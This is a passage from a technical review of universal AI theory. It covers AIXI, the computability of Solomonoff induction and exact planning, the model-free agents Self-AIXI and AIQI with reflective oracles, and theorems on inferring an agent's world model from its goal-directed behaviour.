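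This defence is sound, but it applies equally to an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which is also the best possible agent by its own weights. How persuasive the defence is depends on whether there is a reason to trust the prior. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. They suggest that a remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Records of other agents pulling lever R could distinguish A from B without a risky test. But Genewein and colleagues also note that watching others act can leave out causal information that a decision-maker needs.

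All of these results assume unlimited computation. AIXI updates its beliefs perfectly and searches every possible future, so its failures in the negative results can't come from a shortage of computing power. A larger model or a deeper search would not by itself give an agent evidence about actions it never takes.

The negative theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the environment that defeats a given computable agent is about as complex as the agent itself, and that the world isn't generally set up to defeat anyone. They make an exception for environments that contain other learning agents. The positive theorems describe only behaviour in the limit, and most give no indication of how long it takes to get there. None of these theorems can show that a real system has a separate predictor and planner, because they start from agents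 defined with that division.

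## Theorems on how hard each part is to compute

A part of an agent can be small or large in three ways. Its *description length* is the number of bits in the shortest program for it. Its *knowledge* is the information it holds about the particular environment. Its *computation* is the number of steps it takes to produce an answer. AIXI's planner, expectimax, has a short description length. It takes up very little of AIXI's formula, and a programmer can write it in a few lines of code. This doesn't show that planning is a trivial addition to a good predictor, because description length doesn't measure knowledge or computation.

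### Degrees of incomputability

Neither AIXI nor the intelligence measure built around it is computable, as Genewein and colleagues note, but some incomputable tasks are harder than others. The best-known incomputable task is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this correctly for all programs. However, a program can eventually reach the right answer by starting with "no", running the given program, and changing the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once, but while the given program is still running, nobody can tell whether the current answer is final.

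A task is *limit computable* if some program can keep revising its answer until it is right. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines a limit-computable quantity as one that a program can approximate as closely as one likes, but with unknown precision at any given time. With an ordinary computable quantity, the user can choose the precision in advance.

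Some tasks are harder still, such as deciding whether a program will keep printing forever. The program may print nothing for a million steps and then print another bit, so the obvious guess can keep changing forever, and no other method of guessing eventually settles on the right answer for every program. The *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts tasks by how often the phrases "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. For example, a program halts if *there is* a step at which it stops, and it prints forever if *for every* number of bits *there is* a step by which it has printed that many.

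Here, computable tasks are level 1 and limit-computable tasks are level 2. Each higher level needs an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for machines one level down. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a model of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be of any use in practical research, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything above level 2.

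### The level of Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, because for any computable predictor, a short program can generate a sequence that the predictor can't learn. The program runs the predictor on the bits so far and then prints whichever bit has the lower predicted probability. If Solomonoff's predictor were computable, the resulting sequence would be too, and the predictor would learn it, since Solomonoff proved that it learns every computable sequence. But it can't learn this one, because each bit is the one it gave the lower probability.

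The predictor is limit computable, however. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe how to approximate it. Their method runs all programs in parallel, and whenever a program of length $\ell$ finishes printing a string, it adds $2^{-\ell}$ to that string's weight. The weights never decrease, but a prediction is a ratio of two weights, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the programs that have finished give a weight of 1/64 to a 1 as the next bit and 3/64 to a 0. The probability of a 1 is 25%. If a slow 5-bit program then finishes and prints a 1, it adds 1/32, and the probability rises to 50%. The estimates eventually settle down, but nobody can know when the last important program has finished.

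Small changes to the definition of the prior can change how hard it is to compute. Some programs print a string and then nothing more, so the weights of the string's two continuations add up to less than the weight of the string. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to one fixes this, and the resulting *normalized* prior is still limit computable. Discarding every program that doesn't print forever also fixes it, but the predictions from the remaining programs are at level 3, and Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines these predictions are not limit computable.

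### What exact planning adds

The difficulty that planning adds is easiest to see when the environment is known and computable, because the agent then has nothing to learn. Leike and Hutter prove that an *ε-optimal* policy, whose value is always within ε of the best possible, is computable in this case. Discounting makes all rewards beyond some horizon worth less than ε/2 in total, so the planner can ignore them and search a finite tree. The exactly optimal policy is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

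The extra level comes from the arg max, the step that turns values into an action. The agent can take either of two equally good actions, but it is hard to determine whether they are equally good. If their values differ, increasingly accurate estimates will eventually show which is higher. If the values are equal, the order of the estimates may keep changing forever, and the agent's provisional choice may change each time. An agent that switches only when another action looks better by a fixed margin will eventually stop switching, and it loses very little reward.

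One of Leike and Hutter's proofs uses an environment with two actions. Action B gives a reward of 1 forever. Action A does the same only if a program, drawn at random from an infinite list, eventually halts. The two actions are therefore equally good only if every program on the list halts. An agent that prefers A in a tie has to settle whether they all do, which isn't limit computable. Settling it earns the agent no extra reward, because B is always at least as good as A.

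A second problem came from Hutter's definition of value for an infinite horizon, which counted only rewards in futures that continue forever, although some of AIXI's hypothetical environments can end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, followed by zeros forever. Under the original definition, the agent takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's corrected definition counts every reward received, which fixes the mistake and lowers AIXI by one level.

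| Agent with an infinite horizon | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment | Level 2 | Level 1 (computable) |
| AIXI, corrected definition | Level 3 | Level 2 (limit computable) |
| AIXI, original definition | Level 4 | Level 3 |

The levels in the table are upper limits. Exact AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. The stronger result, that AIXI is not limit computable, applies to the original definition, and its proof uses a specially built universal machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses the corrected definition throughout. Under that definition, exact planning is known to require level 3 in some environments of the kind AIXI considers, but AIXI itself is not known to require it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that some value functions can be approximated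 steadily from below, as the weights of strings can, but notes that this doesn't directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI.

The margin ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the lost value also goes to zero. Better exploration does not require a higher level either. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable variant of BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows slowly enough.

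On this scale, planning adds little difficulty beyond prediction. Near-optimal AIXI is at the same level as its predictor, and near-optimal planning is computable when the environment is known and computable. But the hierarchy ignores running time, so a computation counts as level 1 however long it takes to finish.

### Planning when prediction is easy

A *Markov decision process* is an environment in which the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. If the agent gets only clues about the current state, the process is *partially observable*.

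In the extreme case, an agent sees nothing and wants to bring a machine with a few states into a goal state. Its plan is then a list of actions. Prediction is easy, because the chance that a given list succeeds takes only a few multiplications per action to compute. But no program can determine, for every such machine, whether some list succeeds with more than a given probability. A search through all lists will find a good one if it exists, but will otherwise never end. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that nothing limits in advance how long a successful plan may be. The problem remains undecidable even if the agent may use only a finite memory, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). These results are compatible with Leike and Hutter's result on known environments, because discounting and a margin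 of error together make very long plans irrelevant.

With a fixed horizon, planning is always possible in principle, but it can take a huge amount of computation. If an agent has two actions and each can lead to two observations, every cycle multiplies the number of branches in the expectimax tree by four. There are about a million branches after 10 cycles and about a trillion after 20. The planner must compute a probability for each of these futures, whereas forecasting what actually happens over 20 cycles takes only 20 predictions.

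Expectimax is more efficient than listing every plan. Over five cycles the tree has 1,024 branches, but there are $2^{31}$, or about two billion, complete plans. Each plan picks one of two options at each of the 31 points where the agent might have to choose.

If the agent can see the state, planning takes far less computation when it merges all branches that lead to the same state at the same time. For 10 states, two actions and 20 cycles, the full tree has about $10^{26}$ branches, but a planner that merges them needs only about 4,000 multiplications. Merging helps much less when the agent can only partly observe the state. Deciding whether any policy beats a given value over a limited number of steps is then *PSPACE-complete*, which places it in a class of problems with no known fast general method. Leike and Hutter mention that this is true even if the agent's actions only gather information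 and never change the hidden state. AIXI's environments are more general still, because what happens next may depend on the entire history. The Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI samples some of the branches instead of working through them all.

### Powerful computable predictors are complex

Solomonoff's predictor is also a single sum in AIXI's formula, but that does not make prediction trivial. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2018) asks whether a predictor that a computer can run could be equally simple and general. He allows it unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

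Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complicated its beginning. But for any predictor, a slightly longer program can print the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence the predictor never learns. A predictor that learns *every* sequence with a description of up to $n$ bits must therefore be at least about $n$ bits long.

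About $n$ bits are also enough. Legg constructs a predictor that stores $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits until $h$ of them have printed one bit more than it has seen. It then looks for one whose output matches the data and copies that program's next bit. Eventually only the $h$ programs that print forever can get that far. Most of the predictor's length is used to store $h$, which no general procedure can compute.

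Expectimax doesn't have to grow like this, because the same few lines work with a predictor of any size. Legg extends his result to reinforcement learning by arguing that an agent must predict the rewards its actions will bring, so very powerful computable agents must be complex too. He also proves that any consistent formal system of mathematics has a limit on $n$ beyond which it can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$. This limit is probably around $n = 1{,}000$.

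The theorem has limited bearing on ordinary prediction, because the sequences that require long predictors are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. To predict the 21st bit, it runs about two million programs for about two million steps each, a total of about four trillion steps. Every further bit roughly quadruples the work. A short predictor can therefore be general enough for most practical purposes, but only with an enormous amount of computation.

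### How the three measures divide

If both parts run on a real computer, the predictor will usually have the longer description, since the planner can be the same short program in every environment. The predictor also holds nearly all the knowledge, because expectimax needs a list of actions, a goal and a horizon, but no facts about how the environment works.

Whether prediction or planning takes more computation depends on the task. Leike and Hutter observe that with unlimited computing power, chess, Go and backgammon become trivial because a program can search the whole game tree, while predicting the stock market, driving a car or babysitting a nephew still seem difficult. The rules of chess are short and perfectly predict what each move does to the board, so almost all the remaining work is search. In babysitting, the main difficulty is predicting how the child will react, and planning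 is of little use without that.

Among practical learning methods, as Leike notes, model-based ones tend to need less data than model-free ones but more computation.

The planner can do without knowledge only if it can search every branch. A chess program that can't do this has to judge which moves are worth examining and how good an unfinished position is. Those judgements are knowledge about chess, and they are part of the planner.

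## Universal agents built without a separate planner or world model

Some universal agents choose their actions almost entirely by prediction, with little search. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions, AIQI predicts only the total reward that each action will bring, and embedded agents use a single model to predict both their own actions and the world's responses. All three have convergence theorems, so they can be used to check whether near-optimal behaviour requires AIXI's separate world model and deep search.

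### Self-AIXI predicts its own actions

AIXI repeats its entire search in every cycle and keeps none of the results. Practical systems such as MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, reuse theirs. MuZero searches some way ahead, then trains a network to predict the action that the search chose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to a universal agent, Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, to model the agent itself. Each action the agent takes shifts the weight in $\zeta$ towards the policies that gave that action a high probability.

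The *action value* $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ after history $h$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on, in environment $\nu$. AIXI compares actions on the assumption that it will act optimally in every later cycle. Self-AIXI assumes that it will act as its self-model predicts:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

For each available action, the agent uses $\xi$ to forecast the observation and reward that would follow, $\zeta$ to forecast its own next action, $\xi$ again to forecast the response to that, and so on. It averages the total reward over these possible futures and takes the action with the highest average. It then updates $\zeta$ on the action and $\xi$ on the response. Unlike expectimax, which also maximizes at every future choice, this calculation maximizes only at the present choice and averages over everything after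 it. Catt and colleagues note that averages are typically easier to estimate.

In the two-lever example, the agent's choice depends on its self-model. Lever L always gives a reward of 0.55, lever R has a one-in-three chance of being the kind that always gives 1, and the agent has three pulls left. If the self-model predicts that the agent will stay with R when it gives a reward and switch to L when it doesn't, starting with R is worth 1.73 and starting with L is worth 1.65, as in AIXI's calculation, so the agent tries R. If the self-model instead predicts that the agent will pull L whatever happens, starting with R is worth only 0.33 + 1.10 = 1.43. That is less than the 1.65 from starting with L, so the agent pulls L, which confirms the self-model's prediction.

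Catt and colleagues expected learning to overcome such problems. At first, the agent's choices are one step better than its self-model's. Once $\zeta$ has learned to predict these better choices, the futures it predicts include one step of improvement, so picking the best action given those futures amounts to planning two steps ahead. If this continues, the agent's effective planning depth keeps growing, although it never searches more than one step.

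Their main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches the best possible value, as judged by $\xi$, along the history that Self-AIXI itself produces. In other words, it ends up doing as well as AIXI by AIXI's own standard. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The real environment is in the class that $\xi$ covers.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class that $\zeta$ covers.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Consider how far the self-model's value falls short of the best possible value. This expected shortfall must not be much larger after the least favourable action than after the agent's usual ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, it may be at most about 5% larger.

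The self-model that always predicts L violates the third assumption. After L, the shortfall is zero, because pulling L twice more is the best plan. After R, the best plan is worth 1.40 and the self-model's plan is worth 1.10, a shortfall of 0.30. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environment. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

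### The grain-of-truth problem

The second assumption, a grain of truth about the agent itself, requires the class of policies in $\zeta$ to include the agent's own policy. This is hard to satisfy. The natural class is the set of all computable policies, but Self-AIXI chooses its actions using universal mixtures that no computer can calculate exactly, so nothing guarantees that its policy is in that set. Adding the policy to the set doesn't solve the problem, because this changes $\zeta$ and therefore the agent's choices, and the new policy may again be missing.

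Game theorists encountered this problem first. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if players meet repeatedly, learn about each other by Bayesian updating, and give positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. For decades, only small classes were known to work. In one, every player cooperates until a chosen date or until somebody defects, then defects forever.

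Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with a *reflective oracle*, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult about questions no program could settle alone. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult that same oracle, which an ordinary oracle for the halting problem can't do. Each query is about whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given $p$.

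This seems to allow a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. To avoid this, the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold $p$ in the query. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which matches the 50% threshold, so the random answer is allowed. The oracle still gives definite answers for other thresholds, such as yes for 40% and no for 60%. A program can therefore find any such probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and ten queries narrow it down to about a thousandth.

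A program that queries the oracle may also run forever without output. The oracle assigns the probability of this to one or more of the possible outputs. This assignment is arbitrary, but it turns every program into a proper policy.

Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all policies computable with access to a single reflective oracle. The class contains every computable policy, a universal mixture over the class, and best responses to beliefs built from that mixture. It also contains a version of Self-AIXI, whose membership fills the gap in the original proof. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so these agents need not be higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than near-optimal AIXI.

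The construction is less convincing for several agents than for one, because separate agents must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. Using one oracle throughout is more natural for a single agent modelling itself.

### Two ways to repair the Self-AIXI proof

Reflective oracles do not help establish the off-policy condition. Wyeth and colleagues call it "slightly unnatural" and note that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. The paper's counterexample to fixed-depth planning also shows that the expected growth in effective depth need not happen. Its remedy is to make the agent search explicitly over a number of steps that increases without limit. Convergence then no longer requires the off-policy condition, but the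 agent again needs the deep search that Self-AIXI was meant to replace.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* keeps the one-step choice and adds random exploration instead. In each cycle, the agent picks a random action with a small probability $\tau$. This makes its guarantees about on-policy prediction useful for actions it would otherwise never take. With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, for example, each action has a probability of at least 0.005 in every cycle, and any sequence of two actions has a probability of at least 1 in 40,000. The error in the agent's forecasts about such a detour may be tens of thousands of times larger than the error in its forecasts about its usual behaviour. But that multiple is fixed, so the error for the detour goes to zero as the error for usual behaviour does.

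The rest of the proof shows that a policy with nearly optimal single actions is also nearly optimal in the long run. If, at every point along every detour of $L$ steps, the agent's policy falls only slightly short of taking the best next action and then returning to the policy, a better plan can gain at most the discounted sum of these shortfalls, plus $\gamma^L$ for everything after the detour. This total is close to zero when the shortfalls are small and $L$ is large.

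With this change, Self-AIXI's loss relative to the best possible policy eventually stays below some $\varepsilon$ that depends on $\tau$. AIXI itself has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring too early. The modified agent still needs a grain of truth about both its environment and its own policy. It also risks irreversible harm because it never stops trying random actions.

### AIQI predicts only returns

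Self-AIXI still has a world model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents an agent without one, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). AIQI predicts only returns, the discounted sums of the rewards that follow an action. Its hypotheses are rules that take the history and a proposed action and assign probabilities to the possible returns. AIQI combines these hypotheses in a weighted mixture and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, much as Solomonoff's predictor does with programs.

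Learning from returns involves a delay, because a return over $H$ steps is complete only after $H$ rewards, whereas an observation arrives immediately after an action. AIQI handles this delay by rotating among $N$ predictors, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. If $H$ is 3 and $N$ is 5, the predictor used at step 101 was also used at steps 96, 91, 86 and so on. Its input is the full history with the actual returns inserted at those earlier steps. The return from step 96 depends on the rewards at steps 96, 97 and 98, so it is known before step 101.

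A decision at step 101 then works like this:

1. For each action, the predictor gives a probability to each possible return, rounded down to one of $M$ levels.
2. AIQI multiplies the returns by their probabilities and adds them up, which gives one expected return per action.
3. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest expected return. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
4. When the return from step 101 is complete, AIQI adds it to the record and adjusts the weights of the hypotheses that predicted it well or badly.

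By the theorem, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, suitable settings make AIQI's loss eventually stay below $\varepsilon$ in every environment of the class. The settings can be demanding. For a loss of at most 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, it is enough to add up 66 rewards for each return, sort the returns into 1,000 levels, use 104 predictors in rotation, and act at random in one cycle in 1,000.

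AIQI also needs a grain of truth. The return from an action depends on what AIQI does next, so its hypotheses must include the true distribution of returns under its own policy, and that policy depends on its predictions. Reflective oracles again provide a suitable class of hypotheses. With that class, AIQI improves in small steps by estimating the returns of its current policy, choosing slightly better actions, and then learning the higher returns those actions bring.

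Dropping the world model is a disadvantage when the agent learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose that in each round, a player can either take a reward of 0.5 or open a door and press one of two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing. A previous player opened the door many times but pressed the good button only one time in ten. An agent with a world model can learn from this record what each button does, and will plan to open the door and press the good one. AIQI would also press the good button if it opened the door, but it estimates the value of opening the door from what the previous player did next. The previous player averaged 0.1 after opening it, so AIQI takes the 0.5.

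*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a general version of this result. AIXI is self-optimizing whenever any policy is, even along histories that another policy produced. AIQI lacks this property, because for some class of environments and some earlier policy, a self-optimizing policy exists but AIQI's loss does not shrink even to a small $\varepsilon$. AIQI's near-optimality therefore depends on gathering its own experience. AIXI has weaker guarantees in general environments but makes better use of other agents' data.

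### Embedded agents predict themselves and the world together

Self-AIXI has two mixtures that learn separately. Its actions change only its beliefs about itself, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes *embedded Bayesian agents*, which instead have a single mixture, $\rho$, over hypotheses called *universes*. Each universe generates both the agent's actions and the world's responses, so the same weights give the agent a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(o,r \mid h,a)$.

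One version of the agent plans optimally with the environment model and ignores the self-model. Another plans $k$ steps ahead and uses the self-model to forecast what it will do after that. With $k = 1$, it evaluates each possible action by reweighting the universes as if it had already taken that action, forecasting the response and its own later behaviour, and computing the expected reward. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward and updates the same weights, first on the action and then on the response.

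Joint prediction can lead to different choices because the agent's action counts as evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two identical agents play it repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy and 0.8 to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. They begin by defecting and always make the same move.

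Let $m$ be the prior probability that a policy would have defected in every round so far. The copy hypothesis has weight $0.2m$ because it requires only one such policy, while the other hypothesis requires two and has weight $0.8m^2$. Once $m$ falls below 0.25, the copy hypothesis is more likely. From then on, each agent takes its own cooperation as good evidence that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate forever. If the starting weight on copies is too low, they never stop defecting. An agent that learns about the other player only from observations, and knows that the two moves are independent, would defect whatever the starting weight.

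The prediction theorem for these agents resembles the earlier ones. If $\rho$ gives positive weight to the real universe, which includes the agent, its forecasts of both the world and the agent's actions converge to the truth. The guarantee about behaviour is weaker. Under further conditions, each agent comes to act almost optimally according to its own beliefs, which match what actually happens but may still be wrong about the consequences of actions that no agent takes. With suitably chosen beliefs, any set of deterministic policies meets this standard. Joint prediction does not remove this weakness, which the dogmatic prior also exploits in AIXI.

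*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also introduces an alternative to reflective oracles, the *reflective universal inductor*. Programs can query it for the predictions of a universal mixture that includes those same programs. It doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that run forever, so it stays closer to Solomonoff's original predictor. But a program must limit in advance how many queries it makes for each bit of output, so agents that use the inductor can plan only a finite number of steps ahead and must rely on their self-model for the rest.

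### Whether a one-step choice is still planning

These results show that an agent can behave near-optimally without AIXI's combination of a world model and a deep search. Self-AIXI with random exploration omits the search, and AIQI omits both, at least as explicit components. The theorems hold only in the limit of long experience and rely on idealized predictors.

Choosing the action with the highest predicted value could itself be considered one-step planning. The literature is divided on the wording. Catt and colleagues list Self-AIXI as an agent that doesn't plan, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls Self-AIXI's closest relative a one-step planner. If a planner is anything that returns an action by comparing predicted futures, Self-AIXI is a planner. AIQI nearly meets this definition, but it reduces each future to a single number before comparing.

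If we accept the reply, the remaining planner is very small but still necessary. Without the maximum, Self-AIXI could act only from $\zeta$, which predicts more of what the agent has done before. Reward would no longer influence its actions, and nothing would make its behaviour improve. AIQI would forecast returns but have no rule for acting on them. Comparing actions may matter less after long experience, because $\zeta$ then predicts Self-AIXI's choices closely on the histories the agent encounters. But $\zeta$ can only have learned those choices from an agent that was comparing actions.

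The theorems therefore support the view of Genewein and colleagues that the predictor could do most of the computation in AIXI. But shrinking the planner, as AIQI and Self-AIXI do, puts part of the goal into the predictor, which makes it harder to replace the goal while keeping the predictor. AIXI's mixture forecasts observations and rewards and can be paired with a planner that values them differently. AIQI's mixture instead forecasts sums of one particular reward, and Self-AIXI's self-model describes an agent that pursues that reward.

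## Theorems on what an agent's behaviour reveals about its parts

The idealized agents described so far have labelled parts, but a finished system may not, and an observer may know only how it behaves. Theorems show that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour determines an approximate model of its environment. They also show that behaviour does not determine a unique planner and goal, even if the observer knows the environment perfectly.

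### How either-or goals measure probabilities

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper studies *goal-conditioned agents*, which are policies that take a goal as input and act to achieve it. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

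A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple ones to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

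The agent may fall short of the best possible policy, within a limit set by its *failure rate* $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

If the robot is competent and goes straight to the engineer, then the repair was probably not much more likely to succeed. The proof turns this kind of inference into a measurement. Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $b$ be any other action. The observer gives the agent a goal with two options:

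- Take action $a$ first. Then try $a$ in state $s$ ten times, and land in $s'$ at most $k$ times.
- Take action $b$ first. Then try $a$ in state $s$ ten times, and land in $s'$ more than $k$ times.

The first action commits the agent to one of the options, and an optimal agent chooses the more likely one. With $k = 0$, the first option requires ten misses in a row. As $k$ rises, the first option gets easier and the second gets harder, so the agent eventually switches from $b$ to $a$. Suppose that $P = 0.3$. The chance of landing in $s'$ at most twice is 38%, and at most three times is 65%, so the agent switches at $k = 3$. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that $P$ lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. The observer needs only the agent's first action for each value of $k$, so the agent never has to carry out the ten tries.

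Failures make the estimate less precise. An agent with a failure rate of 50% could switch at 2, 3 or 4 in this example. More tries reduce this error, and repeating the procedure for every combination of $s$, $a$ and $s'$ gives a complete world model.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

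For $P = 0.5$ and no failures, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. Each try uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one more, so these depths correspond to 25 and 2,500 tries. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 50,001 still reveals $P$ to within 0.01.

The bound is weak for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. An agent that handles only fairly shallow goals may therefore know nothing about unlikely outcomes.

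The theorem's assumption about competence is also demanding. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent whose chance of success on one sub-goal is 1% below the best possible will be 63% below the best possible on a goal that repeats the sub-goal 100 times. For imperfect agents of this kind, the observer can't get unlimited accuracy by holding the failure rate fixed and asking about ever deeper goals.

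Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. Where the agent performs well on these goals, they get a tighter bound on the error. In one test at depth 100, the new bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier one. However, their procedure needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions qualify. They also prove that where the agent performs badly, an incorrect world model can also account for its behaviour.

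### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound gives no information about agents that can achieve only goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove in a companion theorem that no other method would do better for immediate goals. Even if an agent always takes the best action for reaching any given set of states at the next step, its behaviour puts no limits on any transition probability.

Immediate goals require the agent to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If an agent wants a payout on its next pull and chooses lever L over lever R, its choice shows that L is at least as likely to pay out, but not whether L pays out 90% of the time or 9%. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects are.

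The theorem means that success at immediate goals is not evidence of a world model. A short-sighted agent can still have one. For example, a version of AIXI that plans only one step ahead has a universal predictor.

### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained 10 agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

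| Steps of experience | Mean error at depth 10 | Mean error at depth 100 | Mean error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals improved the recovered model, but only up to a point, because the method can't recover knowledge that the agent never acquired. At every level of experience the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered model's accuracy. The model's average error was still low when the agents did well on average, and it fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

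However, each of these agents learned an explicit world model and planned with it, and the method recovered that model from the agent's choices. The test therefore supports the method but provides no evidence that agents without an explicit model contain an implicit one. The same is true of the experiments by Lu and colleagues, whose agents also planned with explicit models.

### Randomness and hidden states

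*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, as long as their failure rate is below 1/2. The rate must be below 1/2 because an agent that flips a coin between the two options always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also looser for randomized agents. With $P = 0.5$, no failures and a depth of 51, it is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

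Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The original goals have a huge number of alternatives, because three successes in ten tries can occur in 120 orders. The simpler goals have the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of misses. If $P = 0.3$, one success is less likely than three misses in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240), so the agent's choices again narrow down $P$.

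More surprisingly, the theorem still holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, or observes nothing at all. Cifuentes explains how this is possible. The goals have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can achieve the best possible success rate by moving at random until it has made all the tries. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and the agent must know $P$ to make it well. The goals also refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred to observations, the result would fail, because an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment.

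This extension does little to explain how an agent could acquire the knowledge. An agent that never observed anything about the state could not learn $P$, so it is hard to see how training could make it competent enough for the theorem to apply.

### Causal models and the good regulator theorem

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved a similar theorem about changes to the environment instead of the goal. An agent that performs well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which is exact if the agent is optimal.

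Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a lamp and an indicator light in a room always come on together. An agent can plan for any goal in that room using only the transition probabilities, which are the same whether the lamp controls the indicator or the indicator controls the lamp. The direction of control matters only if someone disconnects one of the lights.

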